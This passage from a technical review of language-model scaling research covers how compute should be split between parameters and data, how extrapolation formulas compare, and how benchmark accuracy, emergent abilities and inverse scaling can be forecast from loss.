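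Matching the learning rate decay to each run, which Hoffmann's team had considered essential, moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571 on RefinedWeb. The final procedure used a constant learning rate and still gave an exponent of 0.497. Decay lowered the loss, including at larger scales, but had little effect on the best way to split a compute budget.

The remaining gap came mostly from batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each parameter update. With the original batch of about half a million tokens, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Porian's team searched for good settings on small models and fitted rules for how those settings should change with size. Under these rules, the 5-million-parameter model used a batch of 20 text sequences, while the 901-million-parameter model used a batch of 640 and a learning rate less than a fifth as high. The team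 then extended the resulting power law more than 20,000-fold in compute to Chinchilla's budget, and it predicted a best model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

Using the same warmup and batch size for every model did not control for how well each model was tuned, because those settings suited large models better than small ones. Tuning was therefore confounded with size even within a single ladder, and the fitted trend included the effect of better tuning as well as the effect of size.

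Poor tuning of small models also exaggerates how much loss falls with scale. In Porian's runs, the shorter warmup and the tuned settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets, but neither helped much at the largest. The imitation of the 2020 procedure also undercounted the compute of small models, which happened to cancel most of this error, so its curve of loss against compute looked almost the same as the fully corrected one.

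Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the difference to how the OpenAI team counted parameters. They assumed DeepMind's loss formula was correct and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. They then left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers, and fitted a power law as the OpenAI team had done. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones.

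The two laws can agree over the range the earlier study measured. Embeddings make up half the parameters in a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, but a negligible share in a very large one. If model size excludes embeddings, the relation between the best size and compute is not a true power law. A power law fitted to small models is therefore accurate only near their sizes, and its error grows as models get larger.

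Pearce and Song confirmed this by training five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Matching the learning-rate decay to several run lengths raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann's explanation implies it should fall.

Both teams conclude that parameter counting mattered and that decay mattered little. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted figure of 0.73 rather than the raw 0.88, and did not identify the warmup problem. Porian's account seems more complete, because it starts near the raw figure and its experiments used about as much compute as the original ones, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's. How much of the gap each correction explains is less certain, because the answer could change if the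 corrections were applied in a different order.

Later work suggests that tuning matters even more than these studies implied. Lourie and colleagues fitted loss formulas to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the formulas on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 random settings at each scale, they could see no scaling law. With 64, a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. They also counted parameters in six ways, and the choice made little difference. Lourie's team judged how well a formula fits loss, while the earlier studies measured how fast the best model size grows, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

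Learning-rate decay barely changed the best split of compute between model size and training data in Porian's runs, but it cut the error of Lourie's loss forecasts by 98 percent. A developer who trains models of several sizes without decay may therefore be able to use them to choose a good model size, but not to forecast loss accurately.

### Whether a better recipe stays better

A well-tuned ladder shows how one recipe responds to scale. To find out whether another recipe responds the same way, researchers can train a ladder for each and compare how much compute they need to reach the same loss. If the worse recipe always needs, say, 1.4 times as much, its curve of loss against the logarithm of compute is the other recipe's curve shifted sideways, and a comparison at one small size is enough to choose between them. If the ratio changes with scale, the curves have different slopes, and the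 recipe that does better at small scale may do worse at large scale.

The ratio does change for optimizers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the usual choice, with several alternatives on models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Muon, a newer optimizer, beat AdamW, but its lead shrank as the models grew. The paper's own optimizer, ADANA, has a parameter κ that controls how strongly past updates influence the next one. ADANA's lead over AdamW also shrank when κ was 0.75, but it grew when κ was 0.85, until AdamW needed about 40 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

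A single setting of one optimizer thus determined whether its advantage grew or faded. Ferbach and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues, which found that optimizers of Muon's general type did best at small scales but lost part of their lead over AdamW at larger ones.

ADANA's growing lead should be treated with some caution because the researchers were testing their own method. They also searched directly for the best learning rate only on models of up to about 660 million parameters, and used a fitted rule for larger ones. Shorter tests on a different architecture, based on Qwen3, broadly confirmed the results. The shrinking leads of Muon and of ADANA's other setting are harder to attribute to favoritism.

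The best architecture can depend on scale too. Language models contain normalization layers, which keep the network's numbers within a stable range, and developers can place them before or after the main computation in each block. Lourie and colleagues found that placing them before the computation works better as models grow. A ladder shows how the difference changes with size, which a developer could miss by testing only one small model.

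The evidence here on training data mostly concerns how to split a compute budget between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget analysis on C4, a collection of web text, and on computer code from GitHub, and found that the best parameter count grew with compute with exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 0.578 for OpenWebText2 and attributed the higher figure to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. The difference is larger in vision. Porian and colleagues report that Bachmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, which implies that these networks need data to grow much faster than parameters.

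Two recipes can have the same exponent a and still gain differently from scale. When a developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, the part of the loss above the floor E falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). Suppose α and β are both 0.3 for one recipe and 0.4 for another. Then a is 0.5 for both, so both should increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion as compute grows. But ten times the compute removes 29 percent of the reducible loss for the first recipe and 37 percent for the second. Hoffmann's similar exponents on three datasets are therefore good evidence that recipes share a rule for choosing model size, but much weaker evidence that they gain equally from scale.

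Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model with the data held fixed, and they expect comparisons of data to need other techniques. Their work therefore gives developers less guidance on choosing between datasets than on choosing between optimizers.

### How extrapolation methods compare

After training a ladder, a developer must choose a formula to extend it. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) lets researchers compare formulas without a new set of training runs each time. Its creators trained over 1,000 language models and over 1,000 vision-language models, which link images to text, across a range of settings. They saved thousands of checkpoints and trained a separate program to predict the result of any settings in that range, so a researcher can simulate a whole ladder in seconds.

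In the comparison, each method used data from below a compute limit to predict the result at 20 times that limit. For language models, the limit was 10¹⁹ operations and the target was 2 × 10²⁰. Each method combined either the DeepMind formula or a simple power law like the OpenAI team's with one of several ways of choosing which small models to train.

No combination of ladder and formula was best for both language models and vision-language models. When the ladder was a fixed set of sizes, each trained for various lengths, the DeepMind formula came closer to the true loss, but the power law improved more steadily as data accumulated. When CARBS, an adaptive search program, chose the runs, the power law was more accurate for language models and the DeepMind formula was clearly better for vision-language models. CARBS was good at finding low losses, but it concentrated on a narrow range of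 models, and ladders built from the runs it chose predicted the best size poorly.

Both methods predicted the best size well for language models. For vision-language models, the DeepMind formula failed because the analysis kept the 6ND rule for compute, which does not fit models with separate parts for images and text. The power law relates best size directly to measured compute, so it did not depend on that rule.

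These results come from predicted training runs instead of real ones. The predictor ranked held-out language models very well (a rank correlation of 0.95), but its typical error was 0.27, large enough to obscure small differences between methods.

Better formulas may help, though the design of the ladder can matter as much. Hoffmann's formula adds the effects of parameters and tokens, so more text benefits a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two effects interact, as they did in the OpenAI team's original equation. On a published grid of training runs called Farseer, the new formula cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds and to more tokens by over half. For the most distant predictions, the improvement was only about 6 percent. Fitting Hoffmann's formula to only an L-shaped part of the grid quadrupled the error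 of its most distant predictions, while leaving out those runs hurt the new formula much less.

The twentyfold range in *ScAn-Bench* is much smaller than the 190-fold jump from DeepMind's largest fixed-budget runs to Gopher's budget. A method that predicts well over a factor of 20 may still get the floor wrong or miss a slow bend in the curve. Hoffmann and colleagues found such a bend in DeepMind's data when they fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range. The lines gave different projections, and the trend suggested that the best models at very large budgets may be even smaller than their main analysis predicted.

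## From training loss to benchmark scores within one recipe

A developer can use a ladder to forecast a larger model's loss, but usually wants to know how many benchmark questions the model will answer correctly. Lower loss generally brings more correct answers, but how many more depends on the benchmark, how evaluators mark the answers, and where the model falls on the curve relating loss to score, which may bend. A developer can therefore keep its recipe fixed, forecast loss well, and still mispredict a benchmark score by 10 points.

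### Predicting accuracy in two steps

The usual method first predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from scale, then converts that loss into accuracy. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues tested this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) on OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They based their predictions on a "ladder" of 16 smaller models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion, both with the same data mix as the ladder. Training the ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two targets.

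One question in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, describes a woman with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, then offers four endings. In the correct ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct ending, divided by that ending's length in bytes. The evaluation software calculates the same quantity for all four endings and counts the one with the lowest value as the model's answer.

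The first step predicts the task loss L from parameters and tokens with Hoffmann's formula, using new constants for each benchmark. The second step converts L into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here a is negative, so accuracy falls from nearly 100 percent toward chance as loss rises. Bhagia's team could fit this curve to about 1,400 points because checkpoints saved during training fell on the same curve as the finished models.

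| Benchmark | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four benchmarks the forecasts were within about 2 points, even though the targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The large errors were on the two ARC tests of school science questions. On these tests the first step predicted too high a loss, so the target models did better than forecast.

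The fitted constants suggest why. By the ARC-Challenge formula, going from 1.3 to 7 billion parameters lowers the loss by only about 0.03, and further increases in size could lower it by only about 0.01 more. By the MMLU formula, the same increase lowers the loss by about 0.10. The fit to the small models apparently implied that increasing size further would barely improve performance on ARC-Challenge, which turned out to be wrong.

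The same error in loss also shifts predicted accuracy more on some benchmarks than on others. At the steepest part of the fitted sigmoids, an error of 0.01 shifts it by about 2.3 points on HellaSwag but only 0.9 on MMLU. HellaSwag was still easy to predict because its loss hardly fluctuated. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each benchmark's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and found that benchmarks with noisier losses tended to have larger errors in the second step (a correlation of 0.82 across ten benchmarks). A developer can measure this noise before training the large model.

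Some of the noise comes from small tests. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for MMLU's 14,042 questions. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so luck in which questions were chosen can't explain an 11-point error.

Using the loss on general web text instead of the loss on the correct answers reduced the ARC-Challenge errors to 0.9 and 2.5 points but increased the HellaSwag errors to 3.7 and 4.7 points. A developer making a forecast has to choose between them before the large models exist, when the best choice for each benchmark isn't yet clear. Bhagia's team recommends the loss on the correct answers as a general rule because a new benchmark may have little in common with web text, even though the loss on web text had the lower average error on these eight benchmarks.

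### The forecasts for Llama 3 and GPT-4

The sigmoid step came from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). To forecast the ARC-Challenge score of its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta related training compute to the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, and that loss to accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low. It was made at a much larger scale than OLMo 2's, but it covered a single benchmark. Bhagia's team did worst on that same benchmark, so one good forecast is weak evidence that the method is reliable on ARC-Challenge.

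OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by fitting a power law to smaller models and extrapolating about a thousandfold in compute. It predicted the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over the problems, rather than the percentage of problems solved. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80, so progress on hard problems is visible long before a model can usually solve them. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

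### Probability on the wrong answers

The task loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but the mark also depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones. Suppose a small model gives the correct ending a probability of 2 percent and the most tempting wrong ending 1 percent, while a larger model gives them 4 and 5 percent. (The rest goes to other possible continuations.) The larger model has a better task loss, but it chooses the wrong ending where the small model chose the correct one.

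Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Within each family they took one question at a time and calculated how strongly the models' scores on it correlated with their training compute. They then repeated this for each quantity that evaluators calculate on the way from the model's raw output to a mark. These are the results for ARC-Challenge, using rank correlations:

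| Quantity for one question | How evaluators obtain it | Relation to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | Directly from the model | Correlation above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions |
| Probability of the correct answer | By undoing the logarithm | Unchanged |
| Share of the correct answer among the listed options | By dividing by the total probability of the listed options | Correlation above 0.75 for about 40 percent of questions |
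| Brier score | By adding up the squared errors of all the shares | Little or no further loss |
| Accuracy | By checking whether the correct answer has the largest share | A further, clear loss |

Predictability falls most at the step where the wrong options first enter the calculation, and the other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of the right and wrong options both tend to rise with compute, perhaps because better models give more probability to anything that reads like a plausible answer. But for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

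These correlations are for single questions, so they overstate the difficulty of predicting a whole benchmark. A single question is either right or wrong, and one that every model gets right cannot correlate with compute. Over thousands of questions, many of the fluctuations cancel out, so Bhagia's team could predict MMLU to within a point using only the probability of the correct answers. Forecasts become less accurate when the probabilities of the wrong options shift in the same direction on many questions.

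Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by including the wrong options in the intermediate loss. This reduced the second step's average error from 3.6 to 2.75 percent of the true score, but it made the whole forecast worse. The MMLU error rose from less than 1 point to 9 points for the smaller target and 10.4 for the larger. The new loss varied so little between weak and strong models that tiny errors in the first step became large ones in the second. On PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to an accuracy of 83 percent.

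Intermediate measures other than loss may predict benchmark scores better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated the ARC-Challenge accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model over the course of its training. The typical error was 13 points for a fit based on loss, 7 for a sigmoid in the number of training steps, and 2 for the best alternative measure. Extrapolating within a single training run is easier than predicting the score of a model of a different size.

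### Sudden gains

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which models below a certain size did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these emergent abilities. If such jumps are common, a developer cannot predict them by testing small models.

Part of the explanation may be the way evaluators mark answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right, and the model's chance of getting each token right improves steadily with scale. If the ten chances are independent, a model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time gets the whole answer right 0.1 percent of the time. That rises to 2.8 percent at 70 percent per token, 35 percent at 90 percent and 90 percent at 99 percent. A chart of fully correct answers shows a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, even though the model improved steadily. Schaeffer,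 Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many reported cases of emergence were artifacts of this kind, which disappear under a metric that gives partial credit.

Later work supports this for some tasks but not all. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained when the metric changed. Du and colleagues argue that some abilities appear only once the training loss falls below a threshold, which would be a real break in the curve. The dispute is partly about what people want to predict. A smoother metric can show that a model is improving, but a developer whose customers need fully correct answers still has to forecast the steep curve.

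In OLMo 2, a well-documented jump in accuracy depended on the format of the questions. Besides comparing the probabilities of complete answers, Bhagia's team listed the options in the prompt and had the models choose a letter. In this format, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy stayed at chance early in training, rose rapidly at around 70,000 steps and then improved slowly. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose rapidly at around 20,000 steps. Within each model, the rise came at the same point on every benchmark. The models are unlikely to have learned science, social reasoning and practical physics all at once, so they had probably learned to answer with a letter.

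The small ladder models performed at chance, so they were useless for predicting these scores. Bhagia et al. instead had to use checkpoints from the target models, taken after the jump in accuracy, which meant waiting for about half of the smaller target's training run and a quarter of the larger's. Their MMLU forecasts were then within half a point. The two models still needed separate curves, because the same task loss corresponded to a different accuracy in each.

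### Scores that fall before they rise

Some benchmark scores fall as models get larger. In 2022, the organizers of a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize invited researchers to submit tasks on which larger language models do worse, and selected 11. Jason Wei and colleagues then ran the same tasks on larger models, including Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Performance on six tasks was U-shaped, falling at first and then recovering in the largest models. It kept falling on four tasks and improved with scale on one.

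In one of the tasks, hindsight neglect, the model is given the odds and result of a bet and has to answer whether the person was right to take it. If the odds were good but the person lost, the correct answer is still yes. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, apparently because they based their answers on the result, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. Extending the earlier trend would have led to a prediction that GPT-4 would do even worse. GPT-4 also had a different recipe from its predecessors, so its high score does not show that scale alone reversed the trend. The PaLM results are better evidence of the effect of scale, since they compare sizes within one family.

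A U-shape is harder to forecast than a flat start. A developer whose small models all score at chance at least knows that the ladder contains no information about the benchmark, but scores that fall steadily with size look like a clear trend, and a formula may fit them very well even though the trend reverses in larger models.

### How often a simple curve fits

To find out how common such irregularities are, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their own trained models in 2024. They looked for tasks where the score y follows the validation loss x (the loss on text held out from training) according to

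y = a·e^(cx) + b

This makes the score a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss. They found a close fit on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance either worsened with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

The 39 percent figure depends on what counts as a close fit. The paper sorts tasks by the shape of their plots without giving a numerical cutoff, so another team might have classified some tasks differently. Its breakthrough category consists of tasks that a sigmoid describes better than a straight line. Bhagia's method assumes a sigmoid, so it might predict some of these tasks successfully if the ladder reached far enough up the curve. The 39 percent is the share of tasks that follow one formula, and the share that a developer could predict by some method may be higher.

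The finding that trends change with the details of the experiment is harder to dismiss. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on tasks that both projects had used. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy in Gadre's results changed direction as loss fell, while in Magnusson's it followed a clean curve. The projects differed in architecture, question wording and even the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results and none in Magnusson's, but only because Magnusson's models covered a narrower range of losses. Lourie and colleagues had to leave out one shared benchmark, Social IQa, because the software that Gadre's team used marked the wrong answers as correct.

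The relation between loss and benchmark score also depends on the validation text used to measure loss. Gadre's team trained models on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie's team measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to get much better scores for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, changing the validation text reversed which collection looked better. This is mainly a problem for developers who are comparing recipes. A developer with one fixed dataset can use one validation text throughout, but cannot assume that another developer's curve from loss to accuracy will apply to its models.

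Within one dataset, loss seems to be a better guide. In the later *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pre-training data and the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. But this result does not predict what those abilities will be at a loss no model has reached.

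### The case for direct prediction

Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, dispute the view that benchmark scores are unreliable. They skip the intermediate loss and fit accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−log Q = A/C^α

This formula produces an S-shaped curve. If a model answers 5 percent of questions correctly and α is 0.2, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise the score to 15, 30, 47, 62 and 74 percent, so the gains grow at first and then shrink. On multiple-choice tests, the team first rescales the scores so that random guessing scores zero.

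They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicted benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times that compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In their comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to the second step magnifying errors from the first.

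Bhagia's team had come to the opposite conclusion. When they predicted accuracy in one step, the average error exceeded 30 points. Differences between the two studies may explain the disagreement. Bhagia's one-step formula had seven constants to estimate from 16 finished models, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula did not depend on model size at all. Krajewski's formula has only two constants, and the team trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute alone determined both model size and training length. Krajewski's team also extrapolated less than sevenfold, compared with 80- and 200-fold for Bhagia's. It is not clear that the direct formula would keep its advantage in a longer extrapolation.

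The Apple paper also limits where its formula applies. The team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, and found that extrapolation becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. These conditions exclude much of the region where Lourie's team found problems. The limits are reasonable for a developer that can afford to train models above the threshold, but they make the formula no help on a benchmark where every model the developer can afford scores near chance. The twelve benchmarks are also popular tests of general knowledge, mathematics and code, while the 46 tasks included more unusual ones. Both papers could therefore be right about the tasks they studied.

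Krajewski's team trained its main set of models on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and a second set on C4 alone. For the second set, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed no better than guessing. So ten times the compute could add many points to a programming score under the first recipe and none under the second. The team did not test mixture-of-experts models, other optimizers or tuning after pre-training, and warns that the exponents may depend on the recipe.

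### Which tasks improve next

A forecaster may also want to know which tasks will improve most. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined this using published results for DeepMind's Gopher and smaller models in the same family. For each task in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, the post compared the gain from a small model to the 7-billion-parameter model with the gain from the 7-billion to the 280-billion-parameter model. If some tasks respond better to scale than others, the two gains should be correlated. The correlation was about zero, both across BIG-bench tasks and across the individual subjects in MMLU. For PaLM, the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4 percent of the variation in the gain from 62 to 540 billion.

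Several commenters blamed noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 5 points. The author objected that noise should make the correlation negative. If the middle model scores too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. Noise alone would give a correlation of −0.5. The gains among the smallest Gopher models were negatively correlated, as the author would expect for models that mostly guess.

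Another reply pointed out that a correlation of zero could then mean that a real positive relation and the noise were canceling out. The arithmetic supports this. If the true gains have variance v and covariance c, and each score has an independent error with variance σ², the measured correlation is

(c − σ²)/(v + 2σ²)

With a standard error of 5 points, σ² is 25. If true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.25, their covariance is also 25, so the measured correlation would be zero. The author doubted that the two effects would cancel in every dataset. That objection is fair, because the number of questions varies a good deal between tasks. Still, the result is compatible with weak predictability.

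Other replies concerned the small number of model sizes. If each task follows its own S-shaped curve, scores on many tasks could start to rise and level off between 7 and 280 billion parameters, a fortyfold increase. The gain before that step would then be almost no help in predicting the gain after it. Checking whether the curves were smooth would require models of intermediate size. One commenter also argued that comparing a single pair of models gives only one observation, however many tasks it covers, because chance effects in the same two training runs affect all the scores.

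The choice of scale for the scores made some difference. A gain from 90 to 95 percent halves the errors, while a gain from 50 to 55 removes only a tenth of them, so equal gains in points can mean very different amounts of progress. The author repeated the Gopher analysis with log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) and still found no correlation. A commenter who used the logarithm of the error rate found a closer relation, especially among the smaller models. Others asked whether a single outlier or amplified noise had produced that relation, and the participants did not settle the question.

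## Following one model through training and at higher answering effort

Comparing a few model sizes leaves wide gaps between the measurements, and each size is a separate model with its own random initialization. Checkpoints saved during training provide many more measurements of a single model as it improves. However, they only show the effect of training on more tokens, so they help predict how a larger model would perform only if a small model trained for a long time behaves like a large one trained briefly.

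### Small models trained long and large models trained briefly

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, compared the two using checkpoints of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The six models they used ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and had the same tokenizer and the same 300 billion tokens of training text, although their batch sizes differed. They tested each checkpoint on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, with two solved examples in each prompt, and measured its perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

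The curves of average accuracy against perplexity largely overlapped for the different model sizes, so a small model and a large one with the same perplexity scored about the same. Accuracy varied more with size when models were compared after the same number of training tokens, with larger models scoring higher. It also varied more when they were compared after the same amount of compute. In that comparison smaller models scored higher, apart from the very smallest, probably because the large OPT models had seen too little text for their size.

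The match is between averages over 74 tasks. On individual tasks, accuracy fluctuated much more during training, though it still broadly followed perplexity. Models with equal perplexity also differed in some ways. Xia's team generated grammatical but often nonsensical text to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned a higher probability than the 30-billion-parameter model did. The smallest model kept getting better at predicting such text throughout training, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse.

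A small model may also be unable to reach a larger model's loss, however long it trains. In Hoffmann's formula, more tokens shrink only the token term, so a model's loss can never fall below E + A/N^α. With the refitted constants, this floor is about 2.14 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, so checkpoints of the smaller model can't be used to observe behavior at that loss. Even when a small model can reach the larger model's loss, it may need far more compute to do so. By the same formula, the 1.3-billion-parameter model would need about 17 trillion tokens to match a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, which is more than 20 times the compute.

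### Abilities that appear at a loss threshold

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities by model size, which is an unreliable marker. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less compute, because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) instead defines an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

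They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. As in Xia's study, scores for all three sizes followed the same curve when plotted against loss. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose.

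A checkpoint from the middle of a run might differ from a model that finished training on the same number of tokens, because the checkpoint's learning rate has not yet come down. Du's team therefore also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a learning-rate schedule matched to the length of its run. These models largely fell on common curves too. But all 28 stayed close to chance on the four harder benchmarks, so a developer with only those models would have had no data to predict the later rise from.

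The threshold remained when the researchers gave partial credit. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but before the threshold it was no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. This is evidence against the view that emergence comes only from all-or-nothing marking. It also makes question format a less likely explanation here than it was for OLMo 2, whose models seemed to learn suddenly how to answer with a letter. RACE, a reading test with a prompt format similar to MMLU's, improved from the start in Du's models. Du's team suspects that the four benchmarks that improved late are harder.

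Xia and colleagues found a more gradual improvement on six BIG-bench tasks on which only the largest finished models did well. Accuracy on these tasks rose smoothly during training, with most of the gain coming after perplexity fell below 8. A perplexity of 8 equals a loss of about 2.1, but its closeness to Du's threshold of 2.2 means little because loss depends on the tokenizer and the text, and the two projects used different ones. For the same reason, other developers cannot use 2.2 to predict when their own models will start to do well on MMLU.

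### When the training data change

Both studies held the training data fixed within a family. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found out what happens when the data change. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from their own runs and some from published models, and compared models that differed in one respect at a time. For each setup they fitted a curve that converts loss on one body of text, L_x, into loss on another, L_y:

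L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach on each text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. L_y can also be the loss on the correct answers to a benchmark.

Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Changing the number of parameters, the length of text the model reads at once or the optimizer settings barely moved it, and changing the tokenizer usually moved it slightly. Even replacing Llama's transformer architecture with Mamba, which processes text very differently, had a limited effect.

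The following results are for models with about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. Lower numbers are better. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of web pages filtered for educational content, while C4 is a more general collection.

| Architecture and training data | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on answers to five benchmarks | MMLU answers | HellaSwag answers |
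|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models predict general text equally well on average, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu has a much lower loss on MMLU answers, while the one trained on C4 does slightly better on HellaSwag. A curve that predicts benchmark performance from text loss for one training dataset would therefore be badly wrong for the other, and whether its predictions were too high or too low would depend on the benchmark.

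This limits what a developer can infer from other companies' results. Different companies rarely train on the same text, and a successor model usually has a new data mix, so training data are among the most likely differences between model families. A developer can rely much more on results from models trained with its own recipe. Lourie and colleagues rechecked the relation for two ways of placing normalization layers and found that both kinds of model followed a common trend on several tasks. They too expect the relation to break when the data change.

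Mayilvahanan's team trained its models on at most about 20 tokens per parameter. Companies now use far more, with about 60,000 tokens per parameter for Qwen3's smallest model. The results also concern loss on the correct answers, but accuracy depends on the wrong answers too. A few exceptions suggest that data may not be the only influence. Some published models did not fit the expected curve, possibly because they used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. Mayilvahanan's team also cites work by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually adding layers during training changed how loss translated into accuracy.

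### Forecasting from checkpoints

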